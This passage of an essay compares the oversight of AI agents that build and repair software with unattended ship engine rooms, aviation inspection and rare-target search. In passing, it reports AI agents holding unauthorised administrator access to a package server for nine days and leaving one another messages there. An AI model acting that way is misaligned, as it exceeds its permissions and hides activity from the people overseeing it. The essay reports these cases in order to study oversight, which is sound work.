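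Carlucci and colleagues derived this drift from a model and have not observed it. They also describe a slower process that would change what people consider normal. Agents write code, tests and documentation, which later agents and reviewers use as the standard for judging new work. After enough rounds, a reviewer who learned the codebase from this material may see an agent's habitual mistakes as normal. Freund, by contrast, had learned what a normal login looked like before the attacker altered the software.

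In the published frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named official with authority to let a company use a model internally before a full audit, but none with authority to restrict its use again, and no named owner for incident reporting. Someone inside each company may well fill these roles, but an on-call engineer deciding at night whether to halt a test needs to know who that is. Anthropic wrote that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model.

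Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give auditors regular figures on how their safeguards work in practice, including the time from an alert to an intervention. For OpenAI's alert of 19 July, that time was about five and a half hours. The alert of 27 June led to no intervention, so an average of these times would leave it out. Auditors would also need to see the alerts that staff closed without acting.

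## A clinic's software built, checked and repaired by AI agents

OpenAI's staff missed much of what their agents did, but they could open a server and read its logs. The person in charge of one healthcare practice's software had no realistic way to check its code. She had no formal training in software engineering, and a coding agent had built her a platform she could not have built alone.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines how she kept control of the clinic's software. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and reviewed six months of project records, including decision logs, incident records and lists of checks. They compared her account with the records where they could. The software supports scheduling, payroll and note-taking. It also does work that its users never see, such as making backups and controlling access.

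### How a change reached the live system

Nobody designed the workflow in advance. It grew as failures exposed weaknesses, and a typical change came to go like this:

1. The coding agent rereads a rulebook, the current task lists and instructions for recurring jobs, because each session starts afresh.
2. The operator describes the feature she wants, then approves or revises the agent's plan.
3. The agent writes the code and runs the project's tests.
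4. A separate agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
5. The operator tries the change in staging, a private copy of the system.
6. If she approves it, the change goes live.

She could also order a wider audit, in which new agents searched the system and its records for problems the usual review had missed. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing one another's replies. The agents had no access to the practice's live data and could carry a lesson into later sessions only if she approved it.

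The operator therefore handed the coding and much of the technical review to the agents, but decided herself what to release and what they should remember. Like an engineer supervising Google's repair agents, she approved work she had not investigated, though she used the result first. This fifth step left room for incidental inspection, since someone trying out a new payroll page may notice a wrong date in the calendar, but it would not have led her to look at a backup.

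### Monitors that measured a proxy

Several of the backup monitors confirmed only proxies for a usable backup, intermediate events that usually accompany one but can occur without it. Ferris and Bonilla do not list these events. If a monitor checked only that the backup job started, a file appeared and the upload finished, an empty file would pass.

Professional engineers also lose track of whether their backups work. At GitLab, which hosts software projects, the daily backup program failed because it was too old for the company's database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that staff never saw the error emails because the receiving mail server rejected them, and that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. After an engineer deleted data from the wrong database server, the team found the backup storage empty.

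They recovered with a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier, only to get fresher data for a load test. The next most recent copy, made by an automatic daily process, was almost 24 hours old. Like incidental inspection, the extra copy was a useful but unplanned by-product of human work.

American health-privacy rules already describe the outcome a monitor should check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires procedures to keep "retrievable exact copies" of electronic health information, and the surest way to show that a copy is retrievable is to restore it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on reliability engineering, recommends running complete restores automatically and continuously. Google had rehearsed restores many times before Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in 2011, and it recovered more than 99% of the data within the time it had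 estimated.

The clinic could do the same on a small scale by restoring each night's backup to an isolated computer and comparing the backed-up appointments with those in the live system. This job would have to run on a system the coding agents can't reach, because they have no access to live data.

### Checks that fell silent

One of the clinic's audits stopped running without producing an error. If an audit alerts staff only when it finds a problem, they cannot tell whether it has stopped or found nothing wrong.

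A common remedy is to alert staff when an expected signal does not arrive. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes scheduled jobs that contact an outside service each time they run, and the service alerts staff if a job does not make contact when expected. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* applies this to the whole alerting system, using an alert that fires constantly. If that alert stops, an outside service can warn staff that the alerting has broken.

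A check-in shows only that a job ran. In Wu's personal assistant, the 67 checks that ran empty commands for months could have sent check-ins on time every day. Each check-in should therefore also include the number of records the job examined.

Another report at the clinic calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. Suppose there are 100 checks, of which 80 return a result and 78 pass. The report gives a pass rate of 78/80, or 97.5%, but only 78% of all the checks are known to have passed. Two failed, and the results of the other 20 are unknown. If one of the two failing checks then crashes and returns nothing, the reported rate rises to 78/79, or 98.7%. To prevent this, the report has to compare the results with a list of the checks that should have run.

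Counting every missing result as a failure creates the opposite problem, as Sion and April found in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). In their experiment, some agents wrote programs and others wrote tests for them. The researchers' software could not run 282 of the tests and recorded them as failed. In one arrangement, a rule that released only programs with no failed tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 trials. When the researchers ran the tests properly, the number fell to eight.

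One of the building agents found the fault. It had been told to correct its program, but it left the program unchanged and replied that the test software had called the tests without their inputs. The agent had inspected the test software incidentally, and this was useful because people read its reply. Sion and April propose a release report that lists unverified requirements separately and gives no overall score.

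### A repair that caused the trouble

The clinic's most damaging incident came from an automatic repair. A monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted operations. Ferris and Bonilla do not describe the work or the repair, but such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose a payroll job needs 50 minutes and a monitor treats any job still running after 30 as failed. The monitor restarts the job every half hour, so the job never finishes, and the repeated restarts make payroll look broken.

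Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a much larger problem of this kind in October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that new machines went into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Health checks failed on working equipment, and the system removed it from service, then restored it when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-checking system and triggered an automatic failover that took out more capacity. About four hours after connection errors began, engineers resolved them by turning off the failover. AWS planned to limit how much capacity the system could remove.

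Automatic repair can also work well. Google Drive regularly compares the contents of files with the folders that list them, and its developers extended the check to correct mismatches. Google says this turned a potential emergency in 2013 into a problem whose cause could wait until Monday to be fixed by staff. The check examined something users care about, whether their files are there, and people still dealt with the cause. The clinic could get some of the same benefit by having a monitor attempt one repair and then call the operator.

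### Seeing the outcome or reading a report

Staging worked well for anything the operator could see, such as a page or a workflow. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic repair, which could be checked only through other software. In the model of time to notice, *v* was zero for the backups because she never had a reason to look at one. If the monitor measured a proxy, *m* could also be close to zero, and a fault in a backup would remain until somebody needed it.

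This contrast may be sharper in the study than it was in practice. Ferris and Bonilla looked for incidents in which a check had given misleading evidence, and a fault that the operator missed in staging may still be unknown. They also do not report who or what first noticed each of the four failures, or how long each had lasted, so we cannot tell whether incidental inspection caught any of them.

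*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a controlled experiment. AI agents wrote programs for five tasks, some of which included checks to detect trouble as they ran. The researchers then changed the conditions so that many programs failed. The table gives results for programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote. The outcome rule is a simple alarm that goes off when successes fall below half their normal number.

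| Task | Failures missed by the program's checks | Failures missed by the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the capacity of a simulated service | 64% | 8% |
| Compiling a daily report from several apps | 89% | Rule not available |

In the fifth task, a survival game, the checks caught all eight failures. The game Seaquest shows how a check can miss a complete failure. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and one program checked that the number on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one. The check was therefore never triggered, and no alarm went off while rescues fell to zero.

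The outcome rule could not be used for the daily report because the program had no way to check whether its report was correct. The clinic had the same problem with its backups. Codex did far better when its instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check failed. In new programs, the share of failures missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the reporting task, where the checks compared answers from independent requests. Given the same explanation, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the reporting task.

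When the researchers called Codex without saying what had changed, it fixed 69 of the 77 failures in Seaquest that its checks had missed. An operator who cannot read code can still tell an agent what a check is for, and in this experiment one paragraph of such instructions led to the repair of failures that would otherwise have gone unreported.

### Testing the checks

When the clinic's operator confirmed a problem, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any lesson worth keeping. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She tested the checks by recreating the failure and confirming that the right check failed, which is a small version of planting faults.

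This guards against AI-written tests that treat a fault as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment on three software projects with deliberately inserted faults. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the AI-written tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. Such a test can keep a fault in place, because it reports an error when somebody fixes it. Anyone who put the fault back and saw the test pass would know that the test was wrong.

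Recreating past failures does not reveal what nobody has thought to check, so Ferris and Bonilla compared the clinic's checks with four outside sources that had not been used to write them. Two were lists of security risks from the OWASP Foundation, one was a list of 25 common software weaknesses, and the last was the federal security rule for health data. The clinic's checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

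That is a good result for a system that grew by trial and error, although the standards are public and the agents may have learned them in training. Coverage also means only that a check on the subject exists. A monitor that confirmed an upload could have counted as covering the backup rule, even if the uploaded file was empty.

The study covers one operator and one system and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the workflow reduced defects or made the platform secure. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that it did. The operator helped create both the software and the rules for supervising it, so her account may be too favourable. A fair comparison would be with what a small practice could otherwise afford, such as a contractor or bought-in software, rather than with an ideal engineering team. Trained engineers can also miss problems, as GitLab's did before finding its backup storage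 empty.

### Reviewers from the builder's model family

Anthropic's Claude models wrote the clinic's code, reviewed it and carried out the wider audits. Models from Google and OpenAI joined only for difficult decisions. A reviewer from the same model family as the builder may miss the same errors, but the evidence is mixed on whether a reviewer from another company does better.

Sion and April tested this with 46 planted faults in three small services. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. The same model, working as a verifier without access to the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. A model from another company also caught 85.1%.

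For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may simply have been the better reviewer.

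Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested code review on 116 programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, letting the reviewer rewrite the program. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that were correct from 71.6% to 89.7%, while review by GPT-5.5 lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three.

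The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter more than which company made it. Its permissions also matter, because a reviewer that can only list errors cannot break a working program. At the clinic, the operator's trial in staging gave some protection against a bad correction, but only if the correction's effects were visible there.

A reviewer from the builder's own model family could have exposed the misleading pass rate by comparing the results with the list of checks that should have run. A reviewer from another company would not have exposed it by reading only the same report.

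## Ship engine rooms: the rules that let the watch leave

The clinic's operator added checks after failures showed that she needed them. Shipping regulators tried to list in advance what a ship must have before its engineers could leave the engine room unattended.

Engineers traditionally kept watch in ship engine rooms day and night. In response to the spread of automation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, issued its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). The recommendation listed measures "additional to" those that an attended engine room needs, with particular attention to fire and flooding. Similar rules later became part of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, through amendments that took effect on 1 September 1984, according to a U.S. Coast Guard circular.

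SOLAS calls an engine room that can run without a watch a periodically unattended machinery space. Engineers typically work in it during the day and leave it at night with one of them on call. The first rule is that the ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions as one with people in its machinery spaces. To apply that rule, a regulator has to know what those people contribute to safety.

### What an engineer on watch notices

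An engineer walking through an engine room can see a drip or a wisp of steam, hear a pump labouring, smell fuel, and feel through a casing that a bearing is running hot. Some of this is deliberate inspection, since a watchkeeper's rounds include reading gauges and looking into the bilges, where water collects at the bottom of the hull. At about two in the morning on 21 May 2002, the senior engineer on watch aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 found a large leak from a seawater pipe 250 mm across. The ship was in mid-Atlantic with 2,430 people on board, according to the British accident report *Flooding in engine room on passenger cruise ship Queen Elizabeth 2* (MAIB, 2003).

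Engineers also find leaks incidentally. IMCA's *High potential* (2024), a safety bulletin from a marine contractors' association, describes a crew who noticed water leaking in the room next door while doing weekly maintenance on a sea chest, the recess in the hull through which a ship draws in seawater. The leak came from an air-conditioning pipe a few centimetres from the ship's side and always below the waterline.

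### What SOLAS put in the engineer's place

*Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024), a marine engineering blog, summarises the SOLAS rules one by one. The rules specify equipment but not the human task each item replaces, so the left-hand column below is an interpretation.

| What the engineer did | What SOLAS requires instead |
|---|---|
| Smelled smoke or saw flames | Fire detection, including inside the boiler's air casing and the main engine's air spaces |
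| Noticed an overheating bearing | On larger engines, a bearing temperature monitor or a detector for oil mist |
| Saw water in the bilges | Level detection that works when the ship leans or trims normally |
| Noticed that a bilge pump was losing ground | An alarm if water arrives faster than an automatic pump can remove it |
| Called for help | Alarms in the control room and the engineers' cabins, and on the bridge if the officer there needs to act |
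| Stopped a dangerous machine | Automatic shutdown |
| Started a spare pump or generator | Automatic changeover to the standby machine |
| Noticed that the alarm panel was dead | Automatic backup power, and an alarm when the normal supply fails |

Several details of the ship rules would improve the self-repairing computer systems in earlier cases. When a standby pump takes over, the ship keeps moving but the first pump is still broken, so the changeover could be a masking repair. SOLAS therefore requires an alarm for the changeover. It also limits how many failed attempts in a row the system may make to start the main engine. Large ship engines start on compressed air, and endless attempts would use up the air that an engineer needs to start the engine after fixing the fault. The clinic's monitor, which kept "repairing" a healthy job, had no effective limit on repeated attempts.

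The rules also require unanswered alarms to escalate. British law, in *Boilers and Machinery* (2004), requires every ship it covers to have an alarm that someone at the engine controls can sound in the engineers' accommodation. Nobody is at the controls in an unattended engine room, so SOLAS requires the system to sound this alarm itself if another alarm goes unanswered for a limited time. Accepting one alarm must not prevent the system from raising the next.

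### What the engineers kept

The table doesn't cover a hose rubbing against a bracket, rust under a pipe clamp or a bolt working loose. The listed equipment mostly detects a fault that has already become a fire, a flood or a breakdown. SOLAS relies on a general requirement for regular inspections and routine tests to catch gradual deterioration.

This works reasonably well because the engineers come back in the morning. If a hose takes six months to wear through, an engineer who works beside it every day has many chances to see the damage, so losing the night watch makes little difference. But if a pipe breaks at ten in the evening, finding it in the morning is too late, so the ship depends on its alarms. In the model of time to notice, the rules raise *m* for fast faults and leave *v* well above zero for slow ones.

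Before leaving for the night, the duty engineer usually makes a round with a checklist, confirming that the bilges are dry, the fuel tanks are full enough to last until morning, the standby pumps are set to start automatically, and nobody has left a fire detector switched off after welding. Much of this round inspects the automation that is about to take over. It also takes the engineer past most of the machinery, where they may notice something that is not on the checklist.

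An engineer who returns alone to answer an alarm also loses the protection of a colleague who would notice a fall or an injury. IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* defines a "personnel alarm" for this situation. Typically, the engineer must press a button at set intervals, and if they stop, an alarm calls other people to help.

### A fire and a flood

The cargo ship Baltimar Boreas left Newcastle, Australia, late on 8 February 2007 with 45 containers of ammonium nitrate, which miners use as an explosive. Its two engineers worked by day and took turns on call. At 02:50 the fire detection system raised an alarm, and the second engineer found a generator ablaze. The crew released fire-extinguishing gas 15 minutes later, and by 03:40 the fire was out. The ship had lost its main electrical supply and needed a tow, but the listed equipment had worked in an unattended engine room.

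Diesel from a failed flexible hose reached a very hot part of the generator's engine and caught fire. The detector responded to the fire but could not detect the leak. An engineer on watch might have smelled or seen the fuel before it ignited, or might have been standing next to it when it did. The amount of warning would have depended on how long the hose had been leaking.

People working in the engine room by day had an earlier chance to prevent the fire. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Independent investigation into the engine room fire* (2008) found that long-term rubbing had damaged the hose and that several others were in poor condition. Surveys, audits and inspections had all failed to record this. Someone had made unsuitable temporary repairs to the hoses, so at least one person had looked at them closely. Neither the generator's manual nor the ship's safety procedures explained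 when to replace them, so although people were in the room every day, they had no standard for judging when a worn hose was a fault.

The second mate left the bridge to investigate the alarm, although nobody else was on lookout and the ship was in coastal waters at night. An engineer on watch could have checked the fire without leaving the bridge empty. Anyone listing the functions of a post should therefore also ask who will answer its alarms and what that person will have to stop doing.

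A flood in May 2025 shows what can happen when one item is missing. The Oliver Hazard Perry, a three-masted sailing school ship, was moored in Newport, Rhode Island, with only the bosun aboard. It was not operating under the SOLAS rules for unattended engine rooms. NTSB's *Engine Room Flooding aboard Sailing School Vessel Oliver Hazard Perry* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
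| About 21:00 | A freshwater tank alarm brings the bosun below. He looks round the engine room, finds nothing wrong and goes to bed. |
| About 22:00 | A corroded pipe carrying seawater to a generator has broken, and flooding begins. |
| 05:30 | The fire alarm panel records a loss of power, probably because the water has stopped the generator. |
| 07:35 | The panel's faint power-fault alarm wakes the bosun. |

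The flood went unnoticed for about nine and a half hours. Roughly 21,000 gallons came in and did an estimated $1 million of damage. The ship's own pumps could have removed water earlier, but by morning they were submerged and had no power.

The ship had eight bilge sensors, two of them in the engine room, but their alarm panel was also in the engine room. The crew had last tested the sensors in July 2024, and investigators could not tell whether they still worked. Even if they did, the bosun was unlikely to hear the alarm from his cabin. An alarm in the sleeping quarters, which SOLAS requires for unattended engine rooms, would probably have woken him while the pumps could still run. Crew making hourly rounds would have found the water by about 23:00.

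Incidental inspection depends on visits like the bosun's at 21:00. He came an hour too early to find water and had no obvious reason to suspect the pipe. About a year before, an engineer had replaced corroded parts on the other generator's seawater pipes, and the ship had had no dedicated engineer since then. Someone who remembered that repair would have had good reason to check the matching pipe.

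### When people were in the room

Attended engine rooms have a mixed record. On the container ship MOL Prestige in January 2018, engineers were working late on a broken water maker in an engine room designed to run unattended. At 20:58 an alarm went off for overheated oil in a machine that cleans the fuel. One engineer saw steam and oil fumes and then read 120°C on the fuel tank's gauge. The fire alarm sounded about 15 minutes later.

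The crew could not use that time to prevent the fire. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18P0014* found that the tank's high-temperature alarm was set 30°C above the safe maximum and the tank's level indicators were broken. The engine room crew had identified problems during a change of management, but nobody had dealt with them. The fire trapped engineers in their control room, and five of the crew suffered serious injuries.

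In April 2018 an engine on the Finlandia Seaways broke apart and started a fire. The engineer on duty suffered serious smoke-related injuries to his lungs, kidneys and eyes as he escaped (IMCA, *MAIB*, 2021). The chance that a watchkeeper will notice a fault early has to be weighed against the harm the fault can do to them.

Inspection can also fail when people have grown used to a fault. When seawater flooded a machinery space on the New Zealand ferry Arahura, the Transport Accident Investigation Commission traced the flooding to an incorrectly configured valve that the crew had known about for 18 years.

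Alarms can catch what a person nearby would miss. In *And bilge alarm off*, published by the confidential reporting scheme CHIRP, a trawler skipper describes a seawater pipe that failed behind the engine room's insulation, where the water ran down out of sight. A short circuit elsewhere had disabled the main bilge alarm, but a second alarm still worked because its wiring was completely separate. It went off for the first time in six years, and the crew pumped out the water.

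In February 2025, during the Zephyr Venture's voyage to Ecuador, people found a leak caused by corrosion in the housing of a seawater strainer, and the ship received temporary repairs. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Zephyr Venture* (2026) reports that six days after the leak was found, high-level bilge alarms went off while the crew were busy with other jobs, and they found seawater entering the engine room.

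### Ships with no engineer aboard

The next step is to remove the morning visit. In May 2026, IMO adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

Each ship should have its own list, according to the full text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The safety certificate should come with a summary of how tasks are divided and an analysis of gaps in the existing regulations. The ship's operating plan should state which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or program performs each, and who supervises it. Remote staff should not receive any task they cannot do safely from shore. A human master remains responsible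 throughout, but may be ashore if nobody is on board.

The code is most specific about fire. One system, such as a smoke detector, should detect it, and an independent one, such as a camera, should then confirm it. On the Baltimar Boreas, the second engineer confirmed the fire by going to look. The ship should also be able to locate the fire, track the smoke and measure the temperature in neighbouring spaces. For flooding, a system that monitors the ship's stability should report which compartments are affected.

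The section on machinery is much more general. It calls for "measures" to detect malfunctions and failures but does not mention leaking joints, unusual smells or worn hoses. It also says qualified people should be available, on board or remotely, to verify the cause of a fault, but someone ashore has only the readings and pictures the ship sends. If a hose begins to chafe on the first day of a three-week voyage, nobody will walk past it until the ship reaches port. Apart from the periodic surveys, the code does not require anyone to check it then either.

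A designer could fill some of this gap with microphones, thermal cameras, gas sensors and a robot that makes rounds. This equipment could work continuously and compare today's sound or picture with last month's, which few engineers could do from memory. The code's goal-based wording permits such equipment, but it would also let an owner satisfy the section with much less if the national regulator agreed.

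Under the code, owners should also design remote watchkeeping so that staff stay attentive, but the code includes no method for doing this. Bainbridge's evidence that attention fades within about half an hour suggests that keeping staff attentive will be hard when little happens.

### Could an AI operator write such a list?

Listing worked for engine rooms partly because the main hazards were old and stable. Fire, water and loss of power threatened ships long before automation, and regulators had learned from decades of accidents how each one starts. A slow process was therefore tolerable. Almost 13 years separated the 1971 recommendation from the SOLAS amendments, and revisions can take longer. In its *Proposal to transfer the output Review of the 2009 Code on Alerts* (2024), IACS, the association of ship classification societies, asked for work to begin on a review that IMO's safety committee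 had approved years before.

AI systems change much faster. A list that OpenAI wrote in April 2026 would probably not have included agents leaving one another messages on a package server, because they began doing so in May. A large AI operator can gather experience quickly because it runs many copies of the same system, but a new version may make some of that experience out of date.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a fault occurs once in 5,000 years of operation. A fleet of 1,000 similar ships accumulates 20,000 ship-years in two decades, so regulators can expect four cases and have only a 2% chance of seeing none. An operator with 10,000 AI-run servers accumulates 5,000 server-years in the six months before a new version replaces the system and the count starts again. In that time, it can expect one case and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

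The autonomous ships code calls for a new survey after software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability. Owners should also re-evaluate the operating plan after any software change. An AI company that updates its agents every few weeks could not repeat a full survey each time, but it could reserve the full survey for updates that give an agent new tools, new permissions or a new kind of repair, and run automatic tests for the rest.

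Incidental inspection is the hardest work to list because nobody assigned it. For several months before an agent takes over a type of repair, operators could have engineers record everything odd they notice that is not part of the job. The operator would then match each entry to a monitor, as in the SOLAS table, and decide who will cover the entries that have no match. If OpenAI's staff had kept such a record, it would have included the unauthorised account they found while recovering a failed server.

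A record like this leaves out whatever nobody has noticed yet. SOLAS partly addresses this with a general rule that a ship must be as safe with its engine room unattended as with it attended, which applies even where no specific item does. The owner also needs documentary evidence, satisfactory to the ship's national regulator, that the ship is fit to run this way. American railways faced no comparable federal standard when they began relying on bearing detectors instead of crews at the rear of the train.

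The partial withdrawal may be the easiest part to copy. An operator could let agents handle repairs at night and on weekends, and have engineers do a share of the same repairs by hand during the week. Engineers would still have a chance to see faults that develop over weeks, and the operator could compare what is found on the two shifts before deciding whether to end the human one.

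## Scheduled inspection, random sampling and planted faults

An aircraft mechanic who comes to change one part may look at little else, unlike a ship's engineers, who return to the engine room every morning. Airlines therefore schedule a general look at everything in an area, called zonal inspection. It is part of MSG-3, the method the aviation industry uses to plan airliner maintenance. *Zonal Analysis Procedure*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes a visual examination of the entire aircraft, zone by zone, in which the inspector checks systems, engines and structure together for obvious damage, deterioration or irregularities.

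Zonal inspection follows a schedule, but the inspector is not looking for a particular fault. These inspections can therefore replace some of what mechanics notice by chance. Someone inspecting a wheel well might find a chafed hose or a forgotten tool that no checklist mentioned.

An inspection that covers everything can still miss a whole class of faults. In *Development of Transport Category Airplane Electrical Wiring Interconnection Systems Instructions* (2010), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, thought it unlikely that older zonal inspection programmes had considered wiring, except for the most obvious damage. Even a careful inspector may not see cracked insulation on a thin wire.

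The regulator therefore requires manufacturers to analyse the wiring in each zone, along with nearby pipes and ducts that could damage it. Depending on the result, they leave the wiring to the ordinary zonal inspection, give it a general inspection of its own, or order a close examination of particular items. They may also schedule cleaning, because combustible material can build up around wires.

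American airlines must include wiring inspections in their maintenance programmes, according to the FAA's *Incorporation of Electrical Wiring Interconnection Systems Instructions for Continued Airworthiness* (2024). Manufacturers have to label these tasks so that anyone who revises the maintenance schedule can tell why each one is there and doesn't delete it or lengthen its interval by accident.

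In a computer system, a zone could be one server with all its accounts, scheduled jobs, logs and network connections. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a package server for nine days before anyone found out. An inspection on a fixed day each month would have had about a 30% chance of falling within those nine days. A weekly inspection would certainly have fallen within them, but the inspector would still have had to recognise that the new account didn't belong there.

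### Reporting minor oddities

Nuclear power plants also try to collect what staff notice between inspections. Under American plants' corrective action programmes, workers report anything out of order, even a small puddle or a missing label, without first having to show that it is dangerous. A screening group decides which reports need urgent action, which need a routine repair and which only need recording. It makes sense for the group to judge a report's importance, because the person who saw the puddle may not know that three colleagues have seen one in the same place.

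A single plant can receive thousands of reports a year, and screeners have to find the few that matter. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 reports a year, or about 22 a day, and 80 of them point to a serious problem. If the screeners recognise 90% of those 80 and wrongly mark 5% of the rest as serious, they will send 468 reports for urgent attention, 72 correctly and 396 by mistake. They will treat the other eight serious reports as routine.

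A higher reporting threshold would reduce the number of reports, but each worker would then have to decide what to report without seeing the others' reports. Grouping similar reports is more promising. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty computer behind some of Rockset's crashes only after they sorted a year of crashes as one set, and a language model could group a plant's reports similarly.

### How often to look and how many repairs to sample

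The average delay before scheduled inspections find a fault depends on the interval between inspections, *T*, and the chance that each one finds the fault, *q*. A fault can start at any time between inspections, so the first inspection comes *T*/2 later on average. Inspectors miss the fault 1/*q* − 1 times on average, and each miss adds *T* to the delay.

mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

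| Chance of detection (*q*) | Inspection every 30 days | Every 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| 50% | 45 days | 22.5 days |
| 25% | 105 days | 52.5 days |
| 10% | 285 days | 142.5 days |

Doubling the chance of detection always shortens the delay more than doubling the number of inspections does. If monthly inspections find half the faults, finding every fault would cut the delay from 45 days to 15, while inspecting twice as often would cut it to 22.5 days. When detection is poor, the two changes shorten the delay by nearly the same proportion.

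Long inspection intervals are suitable only for faults that develop slowly. FAA guidance gives 3,000 days as an example of how to write an interval. At that interval, if each inspection had a 50% chance of detecting a fault, the average delay before detection would be 4,500 days, or more than 12 years.

The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is often too optimistic. If a panel hides the crack, the tenth inspector will miss it for the same reason as the first. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar distinction for people who review AI systems. Further review can correct a fallible reviewer's mistakes, but it does not help if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise the type of failure in front of them.

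Inspecting every repair an AI system makes would use up much of the time the system saves, so an operator will probably have to sample. If a fraction *f* of repairs contains a particular fault, the probability that a random sample of *n* repairs includes no case of it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of including at least one case requires a sample of about 3/*f* repairs. If the reviewer recognises only half the cases, a 95% chance of finding one requires a sample twice as large.

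| Share of repairs with the fault | Sample if the reviewer always recognises it | If they recognise half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of repairs. An operator with a million repairs a month can use the same sample size as one with 20,000. Sampling can therefore find a bad practice that an AI system repeats with relatively few inspections, but it is poorly suited to finding a single intruder. If one repair in 100,000 shows signs of a break-in, the operator would have to sample about 300,000 repairs.

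Sampling from repairs that look unusual can reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 repairs are faulty, and half of those are among the 500 that took longest. One in ten of the long repairs is then faulty, so a sample of 29 from that group has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty repair. But the operator should keep sampling from the rest, because a new kind of fault may occur in repairs that look ordinary.

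### Why a dedicated watcher misses rare faults

A company could hire someone just to look for faults. That person would probably find fewer than their training results suggest, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

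An increase of that size would make inspections slower to find faults. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults in training, where half the examples are faulty, and 40% at work, where hardly any are. Monthly inspections would then take an average of 35 days to find a fault, compared with the 18 days predicted from the training results.

Many later experiments have found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people wanted more evidence before they reported a target when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. People's ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not change consistently. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the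 average may be too high, but the direction was consistent.

A reviewer who has approved several hundred sound repairs may therefore notice an odd log entry and decide it isn't worth mentioning. More training in reading logs would not necessarily help, because the reviewer has already noticed the entry.

The shift was larger in experiments where people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People who review repairs seldom get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and began to put milder examples into a category as it became rarer. Someone who judges whether repairs are "odd" could similarly report more trivia as real faults become scarcer.

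People are especially likely to miss the rarest kinds of target, even if they often find others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at finding failed backups may still overlook a fault that appears once a year.

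A second possible explanation, mind wandering, calls for a different remedy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. If they are right, shorter shifts should help. Airport screeners at many checkpoints already change position about every 20 minutes.

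Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps. Inserting a burst of frequent targets, with feedback, into a long search for rare ones did work, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms.

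### Planting faults on purpose

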